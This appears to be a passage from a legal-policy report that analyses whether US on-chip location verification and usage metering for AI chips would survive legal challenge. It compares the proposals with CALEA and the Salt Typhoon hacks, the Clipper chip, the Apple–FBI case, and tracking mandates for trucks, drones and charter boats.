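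The hackers also reached information from the surveillance systems that CALEA requires. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, describes this broadly in *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025) as access to lawful wiretap and data requests. In November 2024, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had said more cautiously that the hackers copied certain information subject to law enforcement requests under court orders. Even a list of such requests would be valuable to China, because it could show which Chinese agents the FBI had found. It is less clear whether the hackers used the wiretap equipment to listen to calls.

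There is also no good evidence that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems. They exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). A former official told Gallagher that they used SS7, an old signaling protocol, for some early reconnaissance but not to gain access. A report commissioned by CISA had warned in June 2022 of "major structural vulnerabilities" in the networks, and CISA withheld it from the public for four years. Salt Typhoon is therefore better evidence that mandated surveillance systems attract spies than that they make a network easier to enter.

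### A security duty that lasted ten months

The FCC responded to the hacks by issuing a ruling on section 105 on January 16, 2025, four days before the change of administration. Section 105 required carriers to ensure that interceptions took place "only" with lawful authority, so the FCC reasoned that carriers had to keep out hackers as well as police who lacked that authority. A carrier that left default passwords in place, did not use multifactor authentication or failed to fix known flaws would probably be breaking the law. The FCC applied this duty to a carrier's whole business, because an intruder can enter through an office computer and move from there toward the wiretap system.

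Under new leadership, the FCC voted 2–1 in November 2025 to rescind the ruling (USTelecom, *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA*, 2025). The new majority pointed out that section 105 covers only interceptions "within its switching premises", not a carrier's entire network. It also concluded that "interception" means capturing communications in transit, not reading stored data, and that the FCC could not enforce CALEA without first adopting rules. The FCC preferred to rely on carriers' voluntary promises, such as to fix vulnerable equipment faster and share more information about threats.

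The reversal fits the words "switching premises" more naturally, but the earlier ruling better matched how hackers get in. Together they suggest that Congress in 1994 was thinking more about unauthorized police wiretaps than about foreign intruders.

In July 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, concluded in *Federal Communications Commission—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the FCC's reversal was itself a rule. The FCC should therefore have submitted it to Congress, which has a fast procedure for rejecting new rules. Two months later, senators from both parties proposed security practices and independent certification that carriers could adopt voluntarily, according to DiMolfetta's *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (2026).

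### How chip monitoring compares

CALEA gives little support for checking chips continuously without a court order. For a wiretap, police must gather evidence about a suspect and persuade a judge before the carrier uses its equipment. A routine location check would cover chips whose owners nobody suspected, because its purpose is to find out whom to suspect. Requiring a similar court order for each check would make the program nearly useless, so the government would have to defend it as a regulatory inspection.

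Usage metering could follow CALEA more closely. A chip could store its records in the data center, and the owner would release them only when officials had a court order or other specific authority. This would let officials investigate a company already suspected of hiding a large training run, but it would not help them discover a run that nobody had noticed.

An automated chip check has no obvious counterpart to the employee required by section 105. An employee couldn't approve every message from a server that contacts 100,000 chips a day. A company could still require an employee's approval before it gave BIS a chip's history or changed what the chip reported. That would limit misuse by officials, but it might not stop a hacker who was already in the system.

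The same hacker might prefer to attack Commerce's proposed record of exported chips and their users. Government databases are also vulnerable. Associated Press' *FBI Investigating Apparent Hack of Its Key National Criminal Justice Database* (2026) reports that the FBI was investigating an apparent intrusion into a national law enforcement database it maintains. Given the FCC's difficulties, Congress could impose an explicit duty to secure the whole monitoring system, including the company's office network. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act has only a narrower clause on mechanisms that "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity.

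CALEA is also a weak precedent for regulating equipment that belongs to its user. It applies to carriers that serve the public, not to customers' telephones, and it exempts private networks. The law firm K&L Gates noted in 2006 that this exemption mattered to businesses running their own worldwide networks. An AI company that trains models on its own chips is more like those businesses than like a telephone company. A cloud provider serves the public, but it sells data processing, which CALEA treats as an information service. The government therefore almost certainly couldn't use CALEA itself to require a meter in either company's chips.

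The payment rules offer a more useful model, especially for a domestic retrofit. Congress could pay owners to modify the chips they already have, or exempt those chips until the owners replace them. Data centers replace AI chips much sooner than telephone companies replaced their switches, so an exemption would not last long. The Chip Security Act would work a little like this abroad, since a Malaysian company's existing chips would need a check only if they changed hands. But the company would probably have to pay for the check, and the bill's main incentive is the prospect of looser export controls.

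Chipmakers would have less say over standards than telephone companies had under CALEA, and less chance of defeating them in court. Telephone companies wrote the first CALEA standard, and the FCC had to explain why it was deficient before adding to it. Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would decide which mechanisms were acceptable. The telephone companies won in court in 2000 because the FCC had explained its decision poorly. Chipmakers normally couldn't make that argument, because export controls are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act. The industry would therefore need to get any limits on cost and privacy written into the statute, in terms specific enough for a court to enforce without relying on the Administrative Procedure Act.

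The wording also affects what Commerce could add later. CALEA was extended to broadband eleven years after it passed, without another vote in Congress, because of its clause on replacement services. The June chip text likewise covers "functionally equivalent" products and lets Commerce add further mechanisms. CALEA "does not authorize" law enforcement agencies to require a specific design, whereas the chip text provides only that nothing in the section "directs" Commerce to require a kill switch.

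## The Clipper chip and the FBI's case against Apple

Under CALEA, telephone companies built surveillance capability into networks they owned. The government has also twice tried to get access through the design of a device in the customer's hands. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let the government decrypt them. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple write software that would help it unlock an iPhone. Neither attempt produced a binding ruling, but chipmakers would probably reuse many of the arguments that opponents made.

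### How key escrow worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls on an ordinary telephone. Matt Blaze, who worked at the company's Bell Laboratories, recounts what followed in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). The government worried that criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative encryption chip, known as Clipper. Officials persuaded AT&T to switch to Clipper and agreed to buy a large number of the new devices, which sold for more than $1,000 each.

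Clipper relied on key escrow, which means that a third party keeps a copy of the key needed to decrypt a message. Each chip had a serial number and its own permanent key. The government split its copy of that key between the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department, and the Treasury Department, so that neither could decrypt anything alone. A wiretap would work like this:

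1. At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a temporary key for that call only.
2. Each chip encrypted a copy of the temporary key with its own permanent key. It sent the result, along with its serial number, in a short block of data.
3. Agents with legal authority to tap the call recorded this block as well as the encrypted speech. They read the serial number, using a key common to all Clipper chips, and gave it to the two agencies.
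4. The agencies released their parts of that chip's permanent key. The agents combined the parts, recovered the temporary key and used it to decrypt the call.

An eavesdropper without the agencies' help would have to guess an 80-bit key. AT&T had originally planned to use a common standard with a 56-bit key, so Clipper had about 17 million (2²⁴) times as many possible keys.

The key that an AI chip uses for location verification is less dangerous to the chip's owner because it does not encrypt any data. A thief who copied it might fool customers checking that a rented chip was genuine, but could not use it to decrypt a company's stored models.

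### Purchases and export rules in place of a mandate

No law required anyone to use Clipper. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) called it a "voluntary program". In a directive, the president told the Attorney General to buy the devices with money from a Justice Department fund of forfeited assets. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that officials hoped large government orders would make Clipper the standard in the private market too.

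Export rules gave the government more leverage. Until 1996 it regulated encryption as a munition and usually refused export licenses for products with keys longer than 40 bits. It was willing, however, to let companies export Clipper. Some companies made a strong version of their products for Americans and a weak one for foreigners. Many could not afford to make two, so they sold Americans the weak one too.

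This approach left opponents with little to challenge in court except the export rules. The government can generally decide what equipment to buy, and a phone maker that disliked Clipper could ignore it. An AI chip program could use the same method. If federal agencies rented computing only from data centers whose chips had location verification, a cloud company would struggle to argue that the government had searched or taken its property.

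### Why Clipper failed

Clipper was unpopular from the start. Kehl and colleagues report that NIST asked for public comments and received 320, of which two were favorable. Critics did not want the government to hold the keys, and they distrusted an encryption method that the NSA kept secret. They also asked why criminals would buy a phone that the government had announced it could tap.

In 1994 Blaze found that a user could use Clipper's encryption while preventing the government from decrypting the call. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* pointed out that the flaw did not help anyone eavesdrop, and that people who wanted to avoid wiretaps had easier options, such as a device without escrow. That was probably true, but it was an awkward defense because it conceded the critics' point that criminals could avoid escrow.

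Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" for the chip. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, doubt that it ended the wider policy of key escrow, which the government was still pursuing in 1997. They interviewed 11 people from government, industry, universities and advocacy groups, none of whom named Blaze's finding as the decisive reason the policy ended. Most pointed to the technology industry's argument that foreign customers would not buy products that the US government could decrypt, though one former NSA official gave more weight to court rulings and public anger about privacy. The interviewees were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier.

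The timing fits the industry explanation. By 1996 the government had switched to a plan in which private companies would hold the keys. It offered to let firms export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop products that worked this way. This was an example of what the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes as using export controls to influence companies. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it. American companies could then argue that escrow would shut them out of foreign markets. In 1999 the government announced that it would end almost all limits on exporting retail encryption products.

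Nvidia could also warn about losing foreign customers, but those customers have fewer alternatives than buyers of encryption did in the 1990s. Anyone could copy encryption software, and an industry survey in 1993 counted 143 foreign encryption products against 133 American ones. Advanced AI chips are much harder to make. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that on-chip monitoring would give rival countries more reason to develop their own chips, and that the United States would lose its leverage once they succeeded. That may be right, although China already has a strong reason to develop its own because US rules deny it the best American chips.

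Cost was another problem for Clipper. Blaze notes that the chip required special hardware just when software was making encryption almost free. Location verification mostly avoids this problem, since many existing chips would need only new firmware.

### What the FBI asked Apple to write

In December 2015, Syed Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered Farook's work iPhone, which belonged to the county. The FBI had a warrant and the county's consent, so there was no serious Fourth Amendment objection to the search. But the FBI did not know the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

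On February 16, 2016, a magistrate judge (a junior federal judge who handles warrants and other preliminary matters) ordered Apple to write a special version of the iPhone's operating system that would turn off the automatic erasure, remove the delays between guesses and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. The FBI could not install its own version, because an iPhone accepts only system software signed with Apple's cryptographic key. The order allowed Apple to limit the software to this one phone.

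Apple estimated that the job would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It objected mainly to creating a tool that other investigators would ask for and criminals might steal. Jarvis and Martin suggest that companies also feared losing foreign sales after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance.

### The All Writs Act

The FBI relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". A court that has issued a warrant can therefore sometimes order a third party to help carry it out.

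The leading case is *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). The FBI had a court order to record the numbers dialed on two telephones it suspected an illegal gambling business was using, but the company refused to lease the FBI the lines needed to do this discreetly. The Supreme Court ruled for the FBI by five votes to four. It reasoned that the company was closely connected to the case, since the suspects were using its network, and that the FBI had no other practical way to get the numbers. The burden was also small, because the company used the same kind of recording device in its own business and the FBI would pay for the help.

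Apple could argue that it had sold the phone and had no further part in the case, and that the FBI wanted it to create something it had never made. On February 29, 2016, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein in Brooklyn accepted similar arguments in a drug case. That phone ran an older operating system, so Apple could have extracted some data without writing new software, as it had done for investigators many times. Orenstein still refused to order Apple to help. He concluded that Congress had considered requiring companies like Apple to give such help but had not done so. In CALEA, for example, Congress had limited carriers' duty to decrypt. He thought courts could not use the All Writs Act to give the government a power that Congress had withheld.

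Orenstein also rejected the argument that Apple remained closely involved because it owned the phone's operating system and only licensed it to the user. The same argument could be made about AI chips, since Nvidia licenses much of the software that runs on them. If a license were enough, the government could treat a chipmaker as a party to whatever its customers did.

Neither case produced a precedent. On March 21, the day before the San Bernardino hearing, the Justice Department said an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone. A week later, the department said the method had worked and dropped its request. The Brooklyn case ended in April, when someone gave investigators the passcode.

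The All Writs Act could not authorize a general program of chip monitoring, because a court can use it only to support a case or warrant already before it. It might help agents find particular smuggled chips. If they had a warrant and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence had recorded where the chips last reported from, an order for Nvidia to look up that location would resemble *New York Telephone*. An order to write firmware that made chips report when they were not already doing so would resemble the San Bernardino order. An order to disable the chips would be even harder to get if the Chip Security Act passed in its June 2026 form, because Nvidia could argue, as Orenstein did in Apple's case, that Congress had considered the power and had not granted it.

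### Code as speech

Congress could avoid these problems by writing the duty into a statute, but the statute would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. Apple argued that the San Bernardino order compelled speech by requiring the company to write code that expressed a view it rejected. The EFF added that Apple would be endorsing the software by signing it.

The idea that code is speech comes mainly from challenges to the old rules on exporting encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can express ideas much as a mathematical equation does. It found that the government could not require Bernstein to get a license before publishing. The court then withdrew the decision so that more judges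 could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they reached a decision.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is better authority because the decision still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. Another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it also said that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it.

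Bernstein and Junger wanted to share their code, and the government was stopping them. Apple did not want to publish anything, and the FBI did not care how Apple's engineers expressed themselves as long as the phone stopped erasing its data. Chip firmware is similar to the software the FBI wanted. Engineers have to write source code to produce it, but its purpose is to operate a machine, and the chip's owner may never see the source. The *Bernstein* court expressly left open whether the First Amendment covers the machine-readable version of code.

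### Required reports

Courts have more experience with laws that make businesses disclose facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. A state can compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a business's services if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's purpose and not unduly burdensome.

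*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), known as *NIFLA*, shows the limits of that rule. California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Supreme Court held that the more lenient *Zauderer* test did not apply, because the notice described the state's services rather than the centers' own and because abortion was a controversial subject. The Court also found it unduly burdensome for the state to require unlicensed centers to include a notice in their advertisements in as many as 13 languages.

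A report that a particular chip is in Malaysia would easily satisfy *Zauderer*. It states a fact about the exporter's own product rather than an opinion, and the exporter often needs to know that fact anyway. *Zauderer* was about advertising, not confidential reports to regulators, but this difference probably doesn't help the exporter much, since businesses already have to file many such reports.

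Reporting requirements are more open to legal challenge when they call for judgment. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make online businesses write reports on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. A rule that asked chip owners whether their customers' AI models were dangerous could face the same challenge.

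An order to write new software is also harder to defend than a requirement to report a chip's location. The company must put weeks of skilled work into something it may consider harmful, then vouch for the result by signing it. Commerce could avoid most of this difficulty by offering another way to comply, as the June text of the Chip Security Act does. A chipmaker that may send someone to count the chips instead would have a weak argument that the law forces it to write code.

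### Data about the chip and data inside it

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), a student note in a Harvard law journal, argues that monitoring AI computation could revive the dispute over encryption. One of its main examples is a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, which would have required cloud companies to report when a foreign customer trained a large model with capabilities that could aid cyberattacks. A cloud company knows who its customers are and how much computing they have bought, but to judge what a model can do, it might have to examine the model or its training data. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data with keys that the companies do not hold. They also offer confidential computing, which hides the data even while a chip is processing it. The companies might therefore have to build a way around their own protections.

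Lu considers such a requirement compelled speech. In her view, encryption expresses a company's commitment to privacy, and a back door would force the company to contradict it. She would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A back door into every account would probably fail that test, because only a few customers might be training dangerous models, and they could add their own encryption or split the work into smaller jobs.

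However, governments have long told engineers how products must work, and many of those products now contain software. Carmakers, for example, write code to control emissions, and people don't generally regard that code as an opinion about pollution. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools objected to a law that pressed them to help military recruiters, partly because they would have to send emails on the recruiters' behalf. The Supreme Court held that this speech was incidental to a rule about conduct. A court could reason the same way about firmware. Nvidia's public opposition to kill switches would not change this, because otherwise any company could escape regulation by announcing that it disagreed. Lu answers that code can be both functional and expressive, and *Junger* supports this. But *Junger* also lets judges consider what the code does, so they would probably apply a more lenient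 test than strict scrutiny.

Lu's Fourth Amendment argument is more persuasive. She compares encryption to a lock, which shows that the owner expects privacy. Orin Kerr, a leading Fourth Amendment scholar, has argued that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which the government may translate if it can. Kerr's comparison works best when investigators already have the encrypted text lawfully. It is less helpful to a government that orders a cloud company to open its customers' files, because the company would be searching on the government's behalf.

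Lu sees much less difficulty with metadata, such as how long a training run lasted and how much computing it used. Cloud companies already keep these records for billing, so she expects courts to treat them like the dialed phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland*. That reasoning does not cover a company that runs its own chips, because it has not given its usage records to anyone. A government would need another justification for collecting those records from a meter.

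Location verification does not require access to the owner's data. Lu recommends on-chip mechanisms that report only the amount of computing and where it took place. Ball criticizes a mechanism that would examine a chip's computations for signs of malicious use, calling it at best "a government-mandated security vulnerability" and at worst a back door for surveillance. Commerce would need something like that only if it wanted to know what a model was for, which neither a location nor a count of operations can show.

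## Required trackers in trucks, drones and charter boats

US regulators already require tracking devices in some privately owned vehicles. Federal appeals courts ruled on three of these requirements between 2016 and 2023. Truck drivers lost *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016) in the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. A drone pilot lost *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson* (2022) in the D.C. Circuit. Charter-boat captains won *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (2023) in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. All three devices reported location, but they made it available to different people, and Congress had asked for only two of them.

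| | Trucks | Drones | Charter boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Driver, time, miles, engine hours, and location to within a mile | Serial number, speed, time, and location of the drone and its controller or takeoff point | Exact GPS location |
| How often | At engine start, at each change of duty status, and hourly while driving | Continuously from takeoff to shutdown | At least hourly, all year, with limited exceptions in port or out of the water |
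| Who gets it | The driver and the trucking company, who must show it to officials on request | Anyone nearby with a suitable phone or receiver | The government |
| Cost | Less than the expected savings on paperwork | Not an issue in the privacy ruling | $3,000, plus $40 to $75 a month |
| Did Congress ask for it? | Yes, explicitly | Yes, in general terms | No |
| Result | Upheld | Upheld against a facial challenge | Struck down |

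### Inspecting a business without a warrant

The truck and boat cases depended partly on the rules for administrative searches. The Supreme Court has two tests for these searches, and the more lenient one applies only to "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can expect less privacy because officials supervise them heavily.

The main case on closely regulated industries is *New York v. Burger* (1987). Five plainclothes police officers went to Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked to see his license and his record of the cars and parts in stock. He had neither. The officers copied identification numbers from some of the cars and parts, checked them against a police computer, and arrested him for possessing stolen property.

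The Supreme Court upheld the search. It considered junkyards that dismantled cars closely regulated, because New York required their owners to get a license, keep records and show them to the police. The state had added the inspection rule only in 1979, but similar rules had applied to ordinary junk shops for at least 140 years, and the Court treated auto junkyards as a new branch of the same trade. Officials may inspect a business in such an industry without a warrant if they meet three conditions:

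1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. The regulation would not work properly if inspectors needed warrants. In *Burger*, stolen parts passed through junkyards so quickly that inspectors had to arrive unannounced.
3. The law is an adequate substitute for a warrant. It must tell owners what inspectors may examine, and it must limit the inspectors' discretion over the time, place and scope of a search.

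Other businesses get more protection. *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel* (2015) concerned a city law that made hotels keep details about their guests for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. A hotel owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the city could not punish an owner for refusing without first giving the owner a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker, which is called precompliance review.

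Precompliance review need not slow inspectors much. An officer can issue an administrative subpoena by filling in a simple form, without evidence that the hotel has broken a rule. Most owners will comply, and one who objects can ask an administrative judge to cancel the subpoena. The Court also left in place the duty to keep the records.

Los Angeles had argued that hotels were closely regulated and so had no right to this review. The Supreme Court replied that it had recognized only four closely regulated industries in 45 years: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and auto junkyards. It found that hotels, unlike those four, posed no inherent risk to public welfare. Little wrote in *Opinion analysis*, on the day of the decision, that the Court appeared to be narrowing the exception.

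### Electronic logs in trucks

Federal law has limited truck drivers' working hours since 1935, because tired drivers cause accidents. Drivers used to record their hours on paper, so someone who drove longer than the 11-hour limit could easily leave out the extra time.

The Department of Transportation issued a rule in 2010 requiring electronic recorders for companies that had seriously broken the limits on driving hours. The Seventh Circuit struck it down in 2011 because the department had ignored its legal duty to keep employers from using the recorders to harass drivers. In 2012, Congress ordered the department to require electronic logs in most interstate trucks. The resulting rule affected about 3.5 million drivers.

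Two drivers and their trade association challenged the requirement. They argued that the devices were not automatic enough, since drivers still had to enter some activities by hand, such as loading the truck. The Seventh Circuit rejected this argument, saying that a fully automatic log might need constant video or sensors on the driver's body, which would be "breathtakingly invasive". The court also rejected their arguments that the department had defined harassment too narrowly, done too little to keep the data confidential, and overestimated the benefits.

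The court held that the department did not have to show that the logs were worth their cost, because Congress had already decided to require them. The department had estimated that the logs would save 26 lives and prevent 1,844 crashes a year. The holding helps supporters of the Chip Security Act, because if Congress orders Commerce to require checks on exported chips, an exporter will have similar difficulty arguing that the checks cost too much.

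Finally, the drivers argued that the logs were an unreasonable search. The court found that trucking was closely regulated and that the rule passed the *Burger* test, so it did not decide whether the logs were a search. It reasoned that the government had a substantial interest in preventing accidents, and that warrantless inspections were necessary because drivers often falsified paper logs, sometimes under pressure from employers. The rules were an adequate substitute for a warrant because they gave drivers notice that officials could read the logs at the roadside or during a company audit, and they did not let officials search the rest of the truck. The department had also instructed officials to use the logs only to enforce the limits on working hours.

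The court reasoned that any search occurs when an official reads the log. The device records data all day, but the data stays with the driver and the trucking company, and officials had always been able to inspect paper logs. A chip usage meter that kept its records in the owner's data center would fit this reasoning better than one that sent them to BIS. However, AI companies have no history of showing officials how they use their chips, whereas trucking companies had handed over paper logs for decades.

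The Supreme Court declined to hear the drivers' appeal on June 12, 2017, the law firm Holland & Knight (2017) reported. That made the ruling final, but it doesn't mean the justices agreed with it.

### Remote ID for drones

In 2016, Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to develop standards for identifying drones and their operators from a distance. The resulting rule, known as Remote ID, took effect in stages and covers most drones that weigh more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams). The FAA compares it to a license plate. People within about a mile can pick up a drone's signal on a phone and see its serial number, but only the FAA can match that number to the owner's name.

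The rule also applied to drones that people already owned. Owners could attach a broadcasting module or fly only in areas the FAA had set aside for drones without one. Tyler Brennan, who flew drones and owned a company that sold them, argued that Remote ID amounted to constant government surveillance without a warrant. He asked the court to strike down the whole rule, so he had to show that it would be unconstitutional in every application.

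The D.C. Circuit saw little privacy in an outdoor drone flight, since onlookers can usually see the drone. Brennan pointed out that the government can sometimes violate the Fourth Amendment by tracking people in public, as in *Jones* and *Carpenter*. The court gave three reasons why Remote ID was different:

- The rule required owners to install the equipment but did not tell the police to monitor anyone. The court cited *Karo*, the beeper case, for the principle that installing a tracker only creates the potential for an invasion of privacy.
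- The signals were local and the flights were short. Recreational pilots made about seven flights a month, for a total of about 94 minutes.
- The signal did not name the owner, and the FAA could look up the name only for aviation safety and security.

The second reason is less helpful to a chip program. The FAA first proposed having private companies collect the signals over the internet and store them for the government. It dropped that plan and told the court that it did not intend to keep any record of the broadcasts. Commerce's proposed record of every exported chip's location and user would be closer to the plan the FAA dropped. Chips also run almost all the time, so an owner couldn't avoid the checks for most of the month, as a drone pilot can by not flying.

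But the court worried about stored data because of what it might reveal about a person's life, and a chip's location history would reveal little. *Brennan* would help the government less in defending a usage meter.

The ruling also left room for later as-applied challenges, as Vacek notes in *Case Comment*. Someone who flew a drone low in a fenced backyard, for example, could argue that Remote ID invaded the privacy of their home. Similarly, an AI company that lost a facial challenge to a monitoring law could bring an as-applied challenge if it could later show that officials had used its chip data to learn about a secret project. The court did not decide whether drone flying was closely regulated, because it had found no search that needed to be justified.

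### GPS trackers on charter boats

The charter-boat rule came from the Commerce Department, which also contains BIS. The department's fisheries service wanted better data on fishing in the Gulf of Mexico, so in 2020 it required charter boats to carry GPS trackers. These boats typically take six to eight passengers and account for about 0.2 percent of the fishing in the Gulf. The trackers had to send the boat's position even when the captain was out with family instead of customers.

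A typical owner earned about $26,000 a year from the business. The tracker would cost $3,480 to $3,900 in its first year, or 13 to 15 percent of that income. Before each trip, the captains already had to tell the government whether they were going fishing and where and when they would land, and afterward they had to report their catch. When the judges asked for one example of a captain who had reported a trip inaccurately, the government's lawyer could not give one.

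The Fifth Circuit struck down the tracking requirement on two kinds of grounds, either of which would have been enough. The first was that Congress had not authorized it. The fisheries statute lets the department require equipment that helps enforce the law, but all three judges agreed that the tracker did not do so, because a boat's location doesn't show whether anyone on it is fishing or what they have caught. The statute also allows other "necessary and appropriate" measures. Two judges read this to mean that the benefits must reasonably outweigh the costs, including the loss of privacy, and found that the department had shown almost no benefit.

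The judges also ruled against the department because it had not properly explained its decision, which the Administrative Procedure Act requires it to do. Several members of the public had written that the trackers would violate their "4th Amendment right to privacy". The department treated this as a concern about keeping business data confidential and promised not to disclose the data. All three judges held that the department should have answered the constitutional objection. Two of them also found it irrational to impose such a cost to collect information the government already had.

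The judges set aside a separate duty to report each trip's price, fuel, passengers and crew. The department had announced that it would collect "socio-economic" data, but the court did not think this gave captains fair warning of purely economic questions.

Two of the three judges also wrote that the trackers "very likely violated" the Fourth Amendment, and that they had serious concerns about letting the government follow a boat everywhere. They used those concerns as a further reason to read the statute narrowly, but explicitly declined to decide the constitutional question. The third judge did not join that part of the opinion. A chip owner could cite the case to show that judges worry about continuous tracking, but not as a ruling that it is unconstitutional.

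The two Fifth Circuit judges did firmly reject one part of the trial court's Fourth Amendment reasoning, that the trackers were lawful because fishing is a closely regulated industry. They said the court should have asked about charter-boat fishing in particular, and they found no history of inspecting charter boats without a warrant and no evidence that the boats threatened fish stocks. They even doubted that commercial fishing was closely regulated, although two other appeals courts had said in the 1980s that it was.

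### What happened after the rulings

Two weeks after the decision, Saving Seafood (2023), a fishing-industry news service, reported that the tracking rule was on hold while the government considered what to do next. In 2024, a federal trial court in Maine dismissed lobster fishermen's challenge to trackers that recorded their boats' positions every minute. The court considered lobster fishing closely regulated, and the fishermen appealed. The Maine ruling suggests that the captains' victory will not automatically help other boat owners, though it does not directly contradict the Fifth Circuit, since lobster boats are commercial.

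In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. That case also began with a Commerce Department fishing rule, which required herring boats to pay for observers on board. The decision barely weakens the charter-boat ruling, because the Fifth Circuit had found the fisheries statute clear without deferring to the agency. The Seventh Circuit had deferred to the Department of Transportation's definition of harassment, but the Supreme Court said that earlier rulings of that kind would stand. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have overruled any of the three tracker decisions.

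### How the boat ruling would apply to chips

If Commerce required location verification without a new statute, a chip exporter could use the captains' argument that Congress had not authorized the device. Like the fishing statute, ECRA does not mention trackers, and its general clause covers only "necessary" action. But the government would have much better facts. An export license controls a chip's location, whereas a boat's location revealed little about fishing. The government could not find one false report from a charter captain, but prosecutors allege that chip smugglers have shown inspectors fake servers. In this respect chips are more like trucks, in which the government required the device because of false records.

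The cost comparison also favors the government. By the estimates given earlier, the server network would cost at most $12.50 a year per chip to run, or about 0.04 percent of the price of a $30,000 chip. That excludes firmware development and any work required of the owner. A small reseller that had to send auditors to several countries could be closer to the captains' position.

The charter boat captains also won on the argument that the government had failed to address comments about privacy. Exporters mostly couldn't use that argument, because ECRA exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, so Commerce could ignore similar comments.

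### Are AI chips a closely regulated industry?

No court seems to have decided whether the AI chip industry is closely regulated, and much depends on how a court defines the industry. The Fifth Circuit warned against defining an industry broadly, citing its earlier holding that the medical profession was not closely regulated but that doctors who prescribed controlled drugs might be. "AI chips" is a similarly broad category that includes companies that export chips, brokers who resell them, cloud companies that rent them out and universities that own a few dozen.

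The government would have its best chance with exporters and resellers, which need licenses for many sales and must keep records and investigate suspicious customers. In an earlier case that *Burger* relied on, the Supreme Court reasoned that a gun dealer who accepts a federal license knows that officials will inspect the guns and the sales records. A company that applies for a license to export AI chips has similar notice. Controls on AI chips date only from 2022, but the United States has controlled exports with military uses since the 1940s, so the government could argue that the chip trade is a new branch of a trade it has long regulated, as New York's auto junkyards were.

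The junkyard comparison also fits in other ways. The Court allowed inspections there because junkyards were the main market for stolen cars, and regulators could trace the cars by their identification numbers. Small resellers play a similar role in chip smuggling, and chips have serial numbers. An exporter could reply that export law applies in some form to almost every American manufacturer, and that the Supreme Court has refused to treat all businesses in interstate commerce as closely regulated merely because they follow the same labor rules. A court could avoid making the closely regulated category that broad by limiting it to companies that sell chips requiring a license.

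Even then, the exporter's status would not automatically pass to its customers. An American cloud company with chips in Malaysia could argue that it is in the computing business, not the export business. That argument weakened in November 2026, when BIS began requiring such data centers to investigate their customers and sometimes to get a license before renting out chips.

The government would find it harder to make this case for data centers in the United States. It could start with a passage about nuclear power that *Burger* quotes from an earlier mining case. In that passage, the Supreme Court wrote that it would be absurd to consider only how long the government had regulated an industry, because officials could then never inspect a new and dangerous industry without a warrant. Someone who believes that advanced AI could help build weapons or escape human control would see a large AI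 data center in much the same way.

Nobody can run a nuclear power plant without a federal license, and owners expect inspectors, but an American company can buy 10,000 AI chips and switch them on without asking any federal agency for permission. Newer laws for AI developers mostly concern how they test and document their models. Most of the rules that a data center must follow, such as those on fire safety and electrical wiring, also apply to warehouses and offices. The Supreme Court said in *Patel* that general rules of this kind did not make hotels closely regulated. It also remarked that Los Angeles was wise not to argue that the inspection law itself made them closely regulated. This suggests that Congress could not create the warrant exception for closely regulated industries merely by ordering companies to install meters.

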